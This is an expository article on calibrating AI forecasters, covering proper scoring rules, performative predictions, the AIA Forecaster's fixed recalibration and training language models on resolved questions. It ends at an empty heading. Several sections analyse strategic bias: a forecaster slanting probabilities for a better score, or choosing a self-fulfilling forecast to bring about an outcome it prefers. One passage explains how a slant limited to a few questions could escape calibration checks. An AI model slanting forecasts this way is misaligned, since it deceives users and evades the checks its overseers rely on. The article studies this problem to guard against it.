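# Calibrating AI forecasters and limiting strategic bias in their forecasts

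## What calibration is and when a forecast becomes strategic

An AI forecaster is a system that states probabilities for future events. It may be a language model that puts the chance of a ceasefire by June at 35%, or a hospital program that gives a patient a 20% chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within twelve hours. Readers want these probabilities to match what happens, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They also want each number to be the system's real estimate, not one slanted to get a better score or a preferred result. Meteorologists were working on both problems by the mid-twentieth century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

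A forecast about a bank or an election can change the outcome it predicts. Weather forecasters could mostly ignore this problem, because saying that it will rain does not make it rain, but AI safety researchers have since taken it up. It matters for oracle AI, a proposed design for safe AI that would make predictions about the world without autonomously pursuing goals. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether scoring such a system for accuracy would make its predictions honest.

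### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, over all forecasts that state the same probability. If a calibrated forecaster gives each patient in a group a 70% chance of sepsis, about 70% of them should develop it, and the same holds for every other probability it states. Calibration is measured over groups because a single outcome can't prove a probability wrong. A patient with a 20% chance of sepsis may or may not develop it, and both results are consistent with the forecast. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) traces this difficulty to a lack of repeats, since no two patients share exactly the same history and readings, and no two days have exactly the same atmosphere. Formally, let p be the forecast and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.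 The forecaster is calibrated if, for every value v that it states, the average of p − y is zero among the cases where p = v.

Real forecasters often miss this standard. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more frequent when the stated chance was higher, but the stated probabilities didn't match the observed frequencies, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust them. A calibrator is a function, fitted on past forecasts and outcomes, that makes this adjustment automatically.

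Evaluators usually measure the gap with the expected calibration error, which averages the distance between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on half its questions, where 60% of the events happen, and 20% on the other half, where 20% happen. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A tiny change in the forecasts can regroup the cases and change the error sharply, and evaluators usually compute it over bins of neighbouring probabilities.

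When calibration error is small, a reader who has only the forecasts loses little by taking them at face value. Suppose a reader chooses among actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and always takes the one that would be best if the stated probabilities were true. Collina and colleagues prove that if the calibration error is at most ε, no other rule for turning the forecasts into actions beats this reader's average payoff by more than 2ε. For the forecaster above, that is at most 0.1. But the comparison covers only rules that use nothing except the forecast, so calibration is a weaker requirement than it sounds.

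In a hypothetical ward, half the patients develop sepsis, including 80% of the women and 20% of the men. A forecaster that gives every patient a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a doctor decide whom to treat first. A forecaster that gives the women 80% and the men 20% is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test can't be used to distinguish the two. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) found the same limitation in a standard check for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. In a test with 10,000 simulated forecasts, an ideal forecaster passed, as did one that issued the long-run average distribution every time. A forecaster whose every forecast was wrong very nearly passed.

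The 50% forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how far forecasts move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the events. Sharpness alone is worthless, since anyone can be sharp by saying 0% or 100% to everything. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

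### Scores that make the true report the best one

A scoring rule rewards both qualities with one number per forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (p − y)², and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Some papers flip the signs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats every score as a penalty. It also notes that two public forecasting tournaments use these rules, Good Judgment Open the Brier score and Metaculus the log score.

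For a calibrated forecaster the Brier score measures sharpness directly. Among the cases where it says v, the event happens with frequency v, so the average score there is v(1 − v)² + (1 − v)v², which simplifies to v(1 − v). Averaging over all the values that the forecaster states gives

average Brier score = b(1 − b) − variance of the forecasts,

where b is the base rate. On the ward, the forecaster that always says 50% has no variance and scores 0.25, while the one that separates women from men scores 0.16. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the more general result that, among calibrated forecasts, minimising the loss and maximising sharpness are the same thing. Brier's own illustration used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale (he added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure)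 they scored about 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

Forecasters whose employers graded them had learned to report whatever the grading rule favoured, a habit Brier described as "hedging" or "playing the system". He also wanted a rule that would give them no reason to do this. Simple rules can fail here. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), and the forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.3, so the forecaster does better by feigning certainty.

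Squaring the distance removes the temptation. Let q be the forecaster's belief and p its report. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report p, and the term (p − q)² is zero when the report equals the belief q and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only best policy. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting is a best policy, and strictly proper if, as here, it is the only one.

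The log score is proper too. Its expected value is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. For a belief of 0.7, using natural logarithms, the honest report has an expected score of −0.61 and a report of 0.9 has an expected score of −0.76. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss used to train most current language models is the log score with its sign reversed.

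The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is −4.6. Had the forecaster said 0.1%, the Brier score would barely change, to 0.998, but the log score would fall to −6.9. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Propriety therefore determines what a forecaster should report given its belief, but not which of two imperfect forecasters is better.

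The proof assumes that the report doesn't affect the probability of the event, because the algebra varies p while holding q fixed. This assumption is safe when the event is rain.

### When the forecast moves the event

Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption by means of a reaction function, f(p): the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p. In the weather case f is flat, with the same value whatever the forecaster says. A performative forecast is one for which f is not flat. Their example is a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, while depositors read the paper and decide whether to withdraw. They set

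f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Announced probability of a run | Probability of a run after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

An announcement of 30% is too high, because it reassures enough depositors to bring the chance of a run down to about 25%. An announcement of 75% is slightly too low. Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are correct once their own effect is counted. Such a forecast is called self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, where p = f(p). A forecast of a run therefore has three correct values here, and the true probability depends on which of them the newspaper prints.

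If f is continuous, at least one forecast is correct. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the graph of f must meet the line where the two probabilities are equal. If f is also always less steep than that line, there is only one such fixed point. When people react suddenly, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a navigation service forecasts more than a 50% chance of a jam. If the chance of a jam is 10% when they avoid the road and 90% when they don't, every forecast the service could publish is wrong.

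Once q depends on p, the proof of properness no longer applies, and the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. A forecaster can also affect the world through the reaction function by choosing which number to report, so "bias" now covers more than it did in Brier's day.

### Error, lean and strategy

A wrong forecast is usually an honest error. The forecaster misjudges the bank's reserves and so sincerely but wrongly says that a run is unlikely. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency, which is how well it matches the forecaster's own judgment, from its quality, which is how well it matches the observations. An honest error lowers a forecast's quality but not its consistency. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also allows for honest error. It defines an honest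 predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and a predictor can meet all three conditions and still be mistaken because it lacks data or computing power.

Forecasts can also have directional bias, meaning that their errors tend to go one way. In Brier's table, it rained less often than forecast in every class from 20% upwards, so those forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Such bias doesn't require a motive. A language model might overestimate the chance of coups and crashes merely because people write more about those that happen than about those that don't. If the bias is stable, a calibrator can remove most of it.

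Strategic bias has a different source. A forecaster's slanted report may earn it a better score or help bring about an outcome it favours. Under the plain-distance penalty, for example, a forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely gets its best expected score by reporting 100%. For the second kind, suppose the newspaper's AI favours the bank's survival. The lowest chance of a run that any accurate forecast can produce is 10%. By announcing 0%, the AI can lower the chance to 8.1%, but its forecast is then wrong by about eight points. Neither slant requires anything like a conscious scheme, because training a model for higher scores, or for outcomes its trainers reward, reinforces whichever reports produce them.

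A track record alone may not distinguish strategic bias from other errors. Forecasts that run ten points too low look the same in a calibration table whether the cause is skewed training text or a reward for reassuring forecasts. The bias is strategic if, with the evidence held fixed, the reported forecast would change if the score or the preferred outcome changed. The term "belief" also needs some care when applied to a machine. Oesterheld and colleagues simply assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model and compare its reports with them.

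The hard case is an accurate forecast that the AI chose from several that would each have been accurate. In the bank example, suppose the AI only announces fixed points, and that both 10% and 90% are fixed points. If it announces 90% because it favours a run, its report matches its belief (consistency) and the observed frequencies will match its report (quality), but its choice has still helped to bring down the bank.

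The scoring rule can determine which fixed point a forecaster chooses. At a fixed point p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A forecaster that minimises its expected score will therefore avoid 60% and be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a run is unlikely at one and likely at the other. If the upper fixed point were 95% instead of 90%, its expected score would be about 0.05, and the forecaster would prefer it to 10%.

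Authors disagree about whether a forecast picked this way is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues equate honesty with reporting a fixed point, so the forecast counts as honest, although they regard the incentive behind the pick as undesirable. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition it is not honest, because they require that no preference about downstream effects shape the answer. The stricter definition seems better for judging forecasters, since under a standard based only on accuracy the newspaper's AI could decide the bank's fate unnoticed. But if three answers are all true, something still has to select one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures in which accidents, such as the starting point of the calculation, determine the answer. They also mention that one might instead want a system to choose good fixed points over bad ones. Many depositors would presumably want this too, but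 it gives the forecaster a goal in the world, which the oracle design was meant to avoid.

Influence alone is not a fault in a forecaster. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's remark that forecasts gain value only by influencing their users' decisions. A governor, for example, asks about a hurricane in order to decide whether to evacuate a city. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating so that schools can help those at risk. If the help works, pupils with low forecasts graduate more often than predicted, and the forecaster looks too pessimistic even though its forecasts did what the schools wanted. A good forecaster may even need to predict the effects of its own announcement, because otherwise it cannot find a fixed point, meaning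 a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. Bengio and colleagues draw the line between predicting the effects of one's forecasts, which they count as knowledge about the world, and choosing forecasts for the sake of those effects.

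## Correcting a finished forecaster's probabilities: the AIA Forecaster

Operators who find that a forecaster is miscalibrated can retrain it or adjust its probabilities afterwards. Adjusting them takes little compute, and some of the most accurate AI forecasters rely on it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which the investment firm Bridgewater built to estimate the probabilities of events in politics, economics and technology. The system's last step is a one-line formula that pushes every probability away from 50%.

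### How the system works

The AIA Forecaster runs ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, on the same question. Each copy searches the news independently, choosing new queries based on earlier results, and ends with a written argument and a probability. Single runs are erratic because a copy may miss the key article or choose the wrong base rate. Another language model, the supervisor, therefore reads the ten arguments, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. It then proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the system uses the supervisor's probability. Otherwise, it uses the plain average of the original ten.

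The last step is meant to undo excess caution. In one example from Alur and colleagues, o3 had to estimate the chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, allowed for the upcoming Olympics, and then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge" against unknowns. Alur and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit in the stage of training where people rate their answers. Their other example is less convincing. o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise within a month, close to the historical base rate of about 61%. The index rose, but a single rise doesn't show that 60% was too low.

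### Fitting a calibrator

The usual correction is Platt scaling, which works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope a and adds an intercept b:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b,

where p′ is the corrected forecast. With no intercept, this amounts to raising the odds to the power a. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so a slope of 1.5 gives 27 to 1, or 96.4%, and a slope of 0.5 gives 3 to 1, or 75%.

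| Raw forecast | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.5 | Slope √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 97% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

A slope above 1 corrects underconfidence, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. The intercept moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can correct a directional bias, such as overestimating the chance of "yes".

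To fit the two numbers, an evaluator collects questions that have already resolved and picks the a and b that minimise the average log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and a are both zero, which gives two conditions:

Σ(p′ − y) = 0 and Σ(p′ − y) · log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.

The first condition means that the corrected forecasts average to the base rate of the fitting questions. The second means that the remaining errors have no linear trend in the raw log-odds, so the forecasts are no longer too close to 50% or too extreme overall.

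The AIA Forecaster uses a fixed correction instead of fitting one. The slope is always √3, or about 1.73, a value that Alur and colleagues took from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts so that they couldn't tune it to their own benchmark. The correction has no intercept, so it treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically and can't remove a lean towards either.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept. It divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, so the AIA Forecaster's last step is temperature scaling with T fixed at about 0.58. Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the correction. It sorts the resolved questions by raw forecast and finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes. Suppose events forecast at 60% happened 65% of the time, and equally many events forecast at 70% happened 55% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the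 two groups and maps both forecasts to 60%. It can correct a distortion of any increasing shape, but with few questions it also fits noise in the data.

The choice of method often matters little if the questions used for fitting resemble the new ones. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to forecasts by the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Both lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, and calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034 with Platt scaling and 0.038 with isotonic regression. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) also found almost no difference on 4,974 questions, with isotonic regression scoring 0.0756 and Platt scaling 0.0757. *CHAIN* (2026) compared six calibrators, and temperature scaling performed best on all four of its measures.

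Platt scaling has a clearer advantage over isotonic regression when both are fitted on a different set of questions from the one being tested. Alur and colleagues fitted each method in two ways, on other questions from the benchmark they were testing and on an older set of questions. The uncorrected average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.1071 when fitted on the benchmark's questions and to 0.1104 when fitted on the older ones. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.1097 and 0.1134, so it lost nearly all its benefit with the older questions. The fixed slope of √3, which needed no fitting data, scored 0.1076.

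### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too timid

An average of forecasts can be too close to 50% even if no single forecaster hedges. Suppose two forecasters each see an independent clue about an event that starts at 50%, and each clue points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But two independent clues at odds of 4 to 1 give combined odds of 16 to 1, so the event happens about 94% of the time.

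Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, cite a general theorem that averaging calibrated forecasts always produces a miscalibrated one that lacks sharpness. For two forecasters a short calculation shows the direction of the error. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. Let m be the average of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂. Then

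Cov(m, y) − Var(m) = ¼ Var(p₁ − p₂),

which is positive unless the two forecasts always differ by the same amount. When the average rises by one point, then, the observed frequency tends to rise by more than one point.

The standard remedy, extremising, averages the log-odds of several forecasts and multiplies the result by a number above 1. In the example with two clues, the right multiplier is 2, because the log-odds of independent clues should be added, not averaged. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, it would be 1. Alur and colleagues prove that extremising is equivalent to applying Platt scaling, without an intercept, to a geometric mean of the forecasts. They scale the ordinary average instead, which scored slightly better (0.1076 against 0.1085) and lets them keep the supervisor.

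It is unclear how much of the AIA Forecaster's underconfidence this argument explains. The forecaster's ten agents are copies of one model reading much the same news, so their disagreements are partly noise. Alur and colleagues also do not separate the underconfidence already present in single runs from what averaging adds.

Stretching forecasts away from 50% can also push them in the wrong direction. Peker and Wilkening consider a case where all the forecasters start from a shared prior of 70% and then receive private evidence. If their average forecast is 60%, the evidence pointed against the event, but a slope of √3 moves the forecast up to 67%. Stretching it away from the prior instead would move it down to 52%. Peker and Wilkening estimate the prior by also asking each forecaster to predict the others' average forecast. A fitted intercept can also account for the prior when past questions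 share a similar one, but the AIA Forecaster's correction has no intercept.

### What the correction adds to the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tested the system mainly on ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws its questions from prediction markets and public datasets. They compared its forecasts with the median forecast on each question from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They also built a harder set, MarketLiquid, from 322 actively traded prediction markets, asking about each market on five dates. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

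| Question set | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set (498 questions) | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, updated set (602 questions) | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| Market questions in the original set (76) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| MarketLiquid (1,610 questions) | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

On the original set, the plain average scored 0.1140 and the supervisor without scaling scored 0.1125, both slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. Only the scaled forecasts did slightly better, by a margin too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would scale the superforecasters' medians too. When they did so, the AIA Forecaster kept its lead, even with the slope (1.72) that gave the superforecasters their best score.

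The paper confusingly reports the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system and for Platt scaling applied to the plain average. If both figures are right, the supervisor does not improve the score once the forecasts have been scaled.

The results against markets are weaker than the third row of the table suggests. The version that scored 0.075 on market questions had the market price in its prompt, and without the price the score was 0.085. On MarketLiquid, the market price was clearly more accurate than the AIA Forecaster, although a blend of the two with about one-third weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106, better than either alone. Alur and colleagues report scores before and after scaling on the original ForecastBench set but not on MarketLiquid, so it is unclear how much the correction helps against active markets. *The copier line*, a later paper by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026),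 reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the market price it was given.

All these benchmark questions were about past events, so search results could have leaked the answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results did, and their most pessimistic treatment of suspect questions changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. They also ran the system on open markets, 64 of which closed during the trial. On those, the system's Brier score was 0.100 and the market's was 0.111, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions.

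### Checking calibration

Evaluators often begin with a reliability diagram. They sort forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%, and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster's points form a steeper line, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, while an overconfident forecaster's points form a flatter line. The binned calibration error is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

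That number depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose a bin runs from 60% to 80%. Half the forecasts in it are 62%, for events that happen 72% of the time, and the other half are 78%, for events that happen 68% of the time. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the bin shows no error. Splitting the bin at 70% would give each half an error of ten points.

Finer bins hold fewer forecasts, so chance alone produces larger calibration errors. If 498 questions fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has about 50. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster's forecasts in a bin are all near 70%, the share of those questions that resolve yes will typically differ from 70% by about five points. With 76 questions in total, each bin has about eight, and the typical difference is about 13 points. A raw calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large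 an error a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show on the same number of questions.

The Brier score avoids bins, but it mixes calibration with other things. A decomposition named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Let n_k be the number of forecasts that state the value p_k, let o_k be the frequency with which those events happen, let N be the total number of forecasts and let b be the base rate. Then

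average Brier score = Σ(n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(o_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is resolution, which is how far the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The forecaster in the earlier example says 70% on half its questions, where 60% of the events happen, and 20% on the other half, where 20% happen. Its miscalibration is 0.005, its resolution is 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205. A perfect calibrator would turn 70% into 60% and lower the score to 0.200, but it couldn't lower it further.

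Fair tests also use questions that resolve later than the ones used to fit the calibrator. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* refits the calibrator for every forecast, using only the questions that had resolved by the time of that forecast. If fewer than 150 had resolved, it leaves the forecast unchanged.

### What a calibrator cannot do

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't improve a forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it can still improve a poor Brier score. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it lowered the Brier scores of four models not trained for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three models trained for it by only 0.001 to 0.007. The ranking of likely and unlikely outcomes hardly changed for any of the models. The scaling also needed outcomes from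 the same subject area, so the paper treats it as a measure of how much a correction could achieve, not as a usable method.

A low calibration error after scaling can be a bad sign. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) scaled the confidence that language models stated in their own measurements. The calibration error often fell from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but resolution nearly collapsed. A calibrator can always reach a low calibration error by mapping every confidence to roughly the base rate, which removes all sharpness.

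Calibrators also fail when the forecaster or the questions change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that frontier models are overconfident on prediction markets, the opposite of what Alur and colleagues found in o3. Moving an overconfident forecaster's probabilities further from 50% makes them worse. Even for an underconfident forecaster, moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time.

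Results since 2025 vary accordingly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of a group of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) reports small gains with Kimi K2.5 but no statistically clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), Platt scaling worsened the Brier score of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 from 0.1517 to about 0.154 on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. These results would fit newer models making less timid forecasts, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

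Yuan and colleagues also found that scaling made related forecasts less consistent with one another. If exactly one of three candidates will win, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% do, but a slope of √3 turns them into 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to only 77%. Their own method gives a second language model the forecaster's reasoning on a cluster of related questions, and that model revises the probabilities together. This method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning, so most of the gain came from evidence that a calibrator doesn't use.

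### Opposite errors in subgroups

Because a calibrator's only input is the stated probability, it adjusts every 70% forecast the same way. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on many questions about elections and on equally many about wars. The election events happen 90% of the time and the war events 50% of the time. Overall, 70% of the events happen, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated and Platt scaling leaves its forecasts unchanged, even though they are twenty points too low for elections and twenty points too high for wars.

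Multicalibration addresses this problem by requiring calibration within each group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, such as elections, questions about Asia, and questions that resolve within a month. Collina and colleagues define a forecaster as multicalibrated to within ε if, for every group, the group's share of all cases times its calibration error is at most ε. In the example, each group is half the cases and has an error of 0.2, so the smallest ε the forecaster achieves is 0.1. The weighting allows larger errors in smaller groups. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the cases may still have an error of 0.2.

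Collina and colleagues describe an algorithm that achieves this one forecast at a time. It keeps a list of tests, each of which checks for errors in one group, and gives more weight to the tests that past forecasts have failed. It chooses each new probability, at random if necessary, so that the expected weighted failure is zero or less whatever the outcome. Because the weights keep shifting towards the worst failures, no failure can stay large for long. The method works even if the kind of question changes over time, but it needs feedback from outcomes as it goes, and a forecast about 2040 provides none until then.

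Unlike Platt scaling, multicalibration can improve resolution, because it uses information about each case. In the ward where every patient got a 50% forecast, it would give women and men different forecasts. But it needs more data. The number of cases required grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by ε², where ε is the permitted error, so adding groups requires few extra cases. Calibration at every stated probability, however, takes many tests per group, and the bound then grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many cases. Collina and colleagues point out that a doctor choosing between a few treatments needs only forecasts that are unbiased across the cases in which they recommend each treatment.

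A calibrator can remove a stable slant, but a strategically biased forecaster would more likely slant only the questions that bear on its preferred outcome. If those make up 2% of all questions and the slant is twenty percentage points, they add at most 0.004 to the overall calibration error, far less than chance produces on a benchmark the size of ForecastBench. A multicalibration test could find the slant only if someone had listed those questions as a group and enough of them had resolved. For forecasts near 50%, it takes about 25 resolved questions to distinguish a twenty-point error from chance.

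## Training a language model to give calibrated forecasts

Besides correcting a model's probabilities afterwards with a calibrator, developers can train the model itself to give better ones, using questions that have already resolved. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Forecasts can be scored with a proper scoring rule, and in theory an honest forecast has the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. In practice, the choice of rule and some routine details of the algorithm affect how well calibrated the model becomes.

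### From a resolved event to a training signal

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe the basic training loop in *Future-as-Label*. They choose a cutoff date and use news published before it to generate a yes-or-no question about a later event. One question from their later work, with a cutoff of 15 January 2026, was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March. The model being trained, the forecaster, sees only articles from before the cutoff. A second language model, the resolver, reads later articles and records what happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but the forecaster can't exploit them. All the events resolve after the forecaster's original training data ends, so it can't simply remember the answers.

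The model answers each question several times. Each attempt contains written reasoning and ends with a probability. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The scoring rule grades every attempt against the recorded outcome. The algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get its "advantage". It then updates the model so that attempts with a positive advantage, including their reasoning, become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

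Suppose four attempts at a question state 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the log score.

| Stated probability | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage if the event is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.79 | +0.59 | −0.24 |
| 40% | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| 80% | +0.59 | −0.79 | +0.04 |

On any single question, the most extreme forecast on the correct side scores best. A 60% forecast scores best only on average, over many questions where the evidence is about equally strong and about 60% of the events happen. Since each real event happens only once, the model has to learn from thousands of different questions what probability to assign when the evidence has a given strength.

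*Future-as-Label* applied this loop to Qwen3-32B, an open model, with 5,120 questions and four attempts at each. On 293 later questions from Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 automatically generated questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size that had not been trained this way. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original Qwen3-32B made its calibration slightly worse on both sets.

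However, the untrained model did worse than a forecaster that assigns 50% to every question. Its log scores were −0.721 and −0.717, compared with −0.693 for the constant forecast. Some of the improvement therefore came from removing errors that had put the model below that baseline.

### Five scoring rules with the same optimum

The same company, Lightning Rod Labs, later worked with Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, two researchers on human forecasting, to test whether the choice of scoring rule matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. They trained on 7,076 questions about politics, economics, business, science and sports, with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and tested on another 965. About 28% of the events in the test set happened.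 Each copy received 200 updates, with 32 questions per update and eight attempts per question.

Three of the rewards were the log score, the Brier score (with its sign reversed, so that higher is better) and the spherical score, which divides p, the probability given to what happened, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family of rules that lets the designer choose which probabilities count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

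All five are strictly proper, but they push the model towards the honest forecast with different force. Let q be the true probability and p the stated one. Differentiating the expected reward gives, for every one of these rules,

slope = w(p) · (q − p),

where w(p) is a positive weight that depends on the rule. The slope is zero only at p = q, so all five have the same optimum. The weight is 2 for the Brier score, 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score and 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) for the spherical score. For Beta(α,β), it is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1).

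| Rule | Weight at 5% | Weight at 10% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 21.1 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Brier | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spherical | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 0.000006 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 3.1 | 0.002 |

The log score penalizes a small error near 5% about five times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A scoring rule weighted by Beta(8,8) penalizes the error near 5% about 100,000 times less than the one near 50%, so training with it barely corrects a model that says 5% when the true probability is 8%.

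A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data and perfect training would make the same forecasts under all five scoring rules. These models trained for only 200 updates on 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set. Some errors were bound to remain, and the scoring rule influenced which ones training removed first. The log score also punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, so a single surprise can more easily dominate an update.

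### What each rule produced

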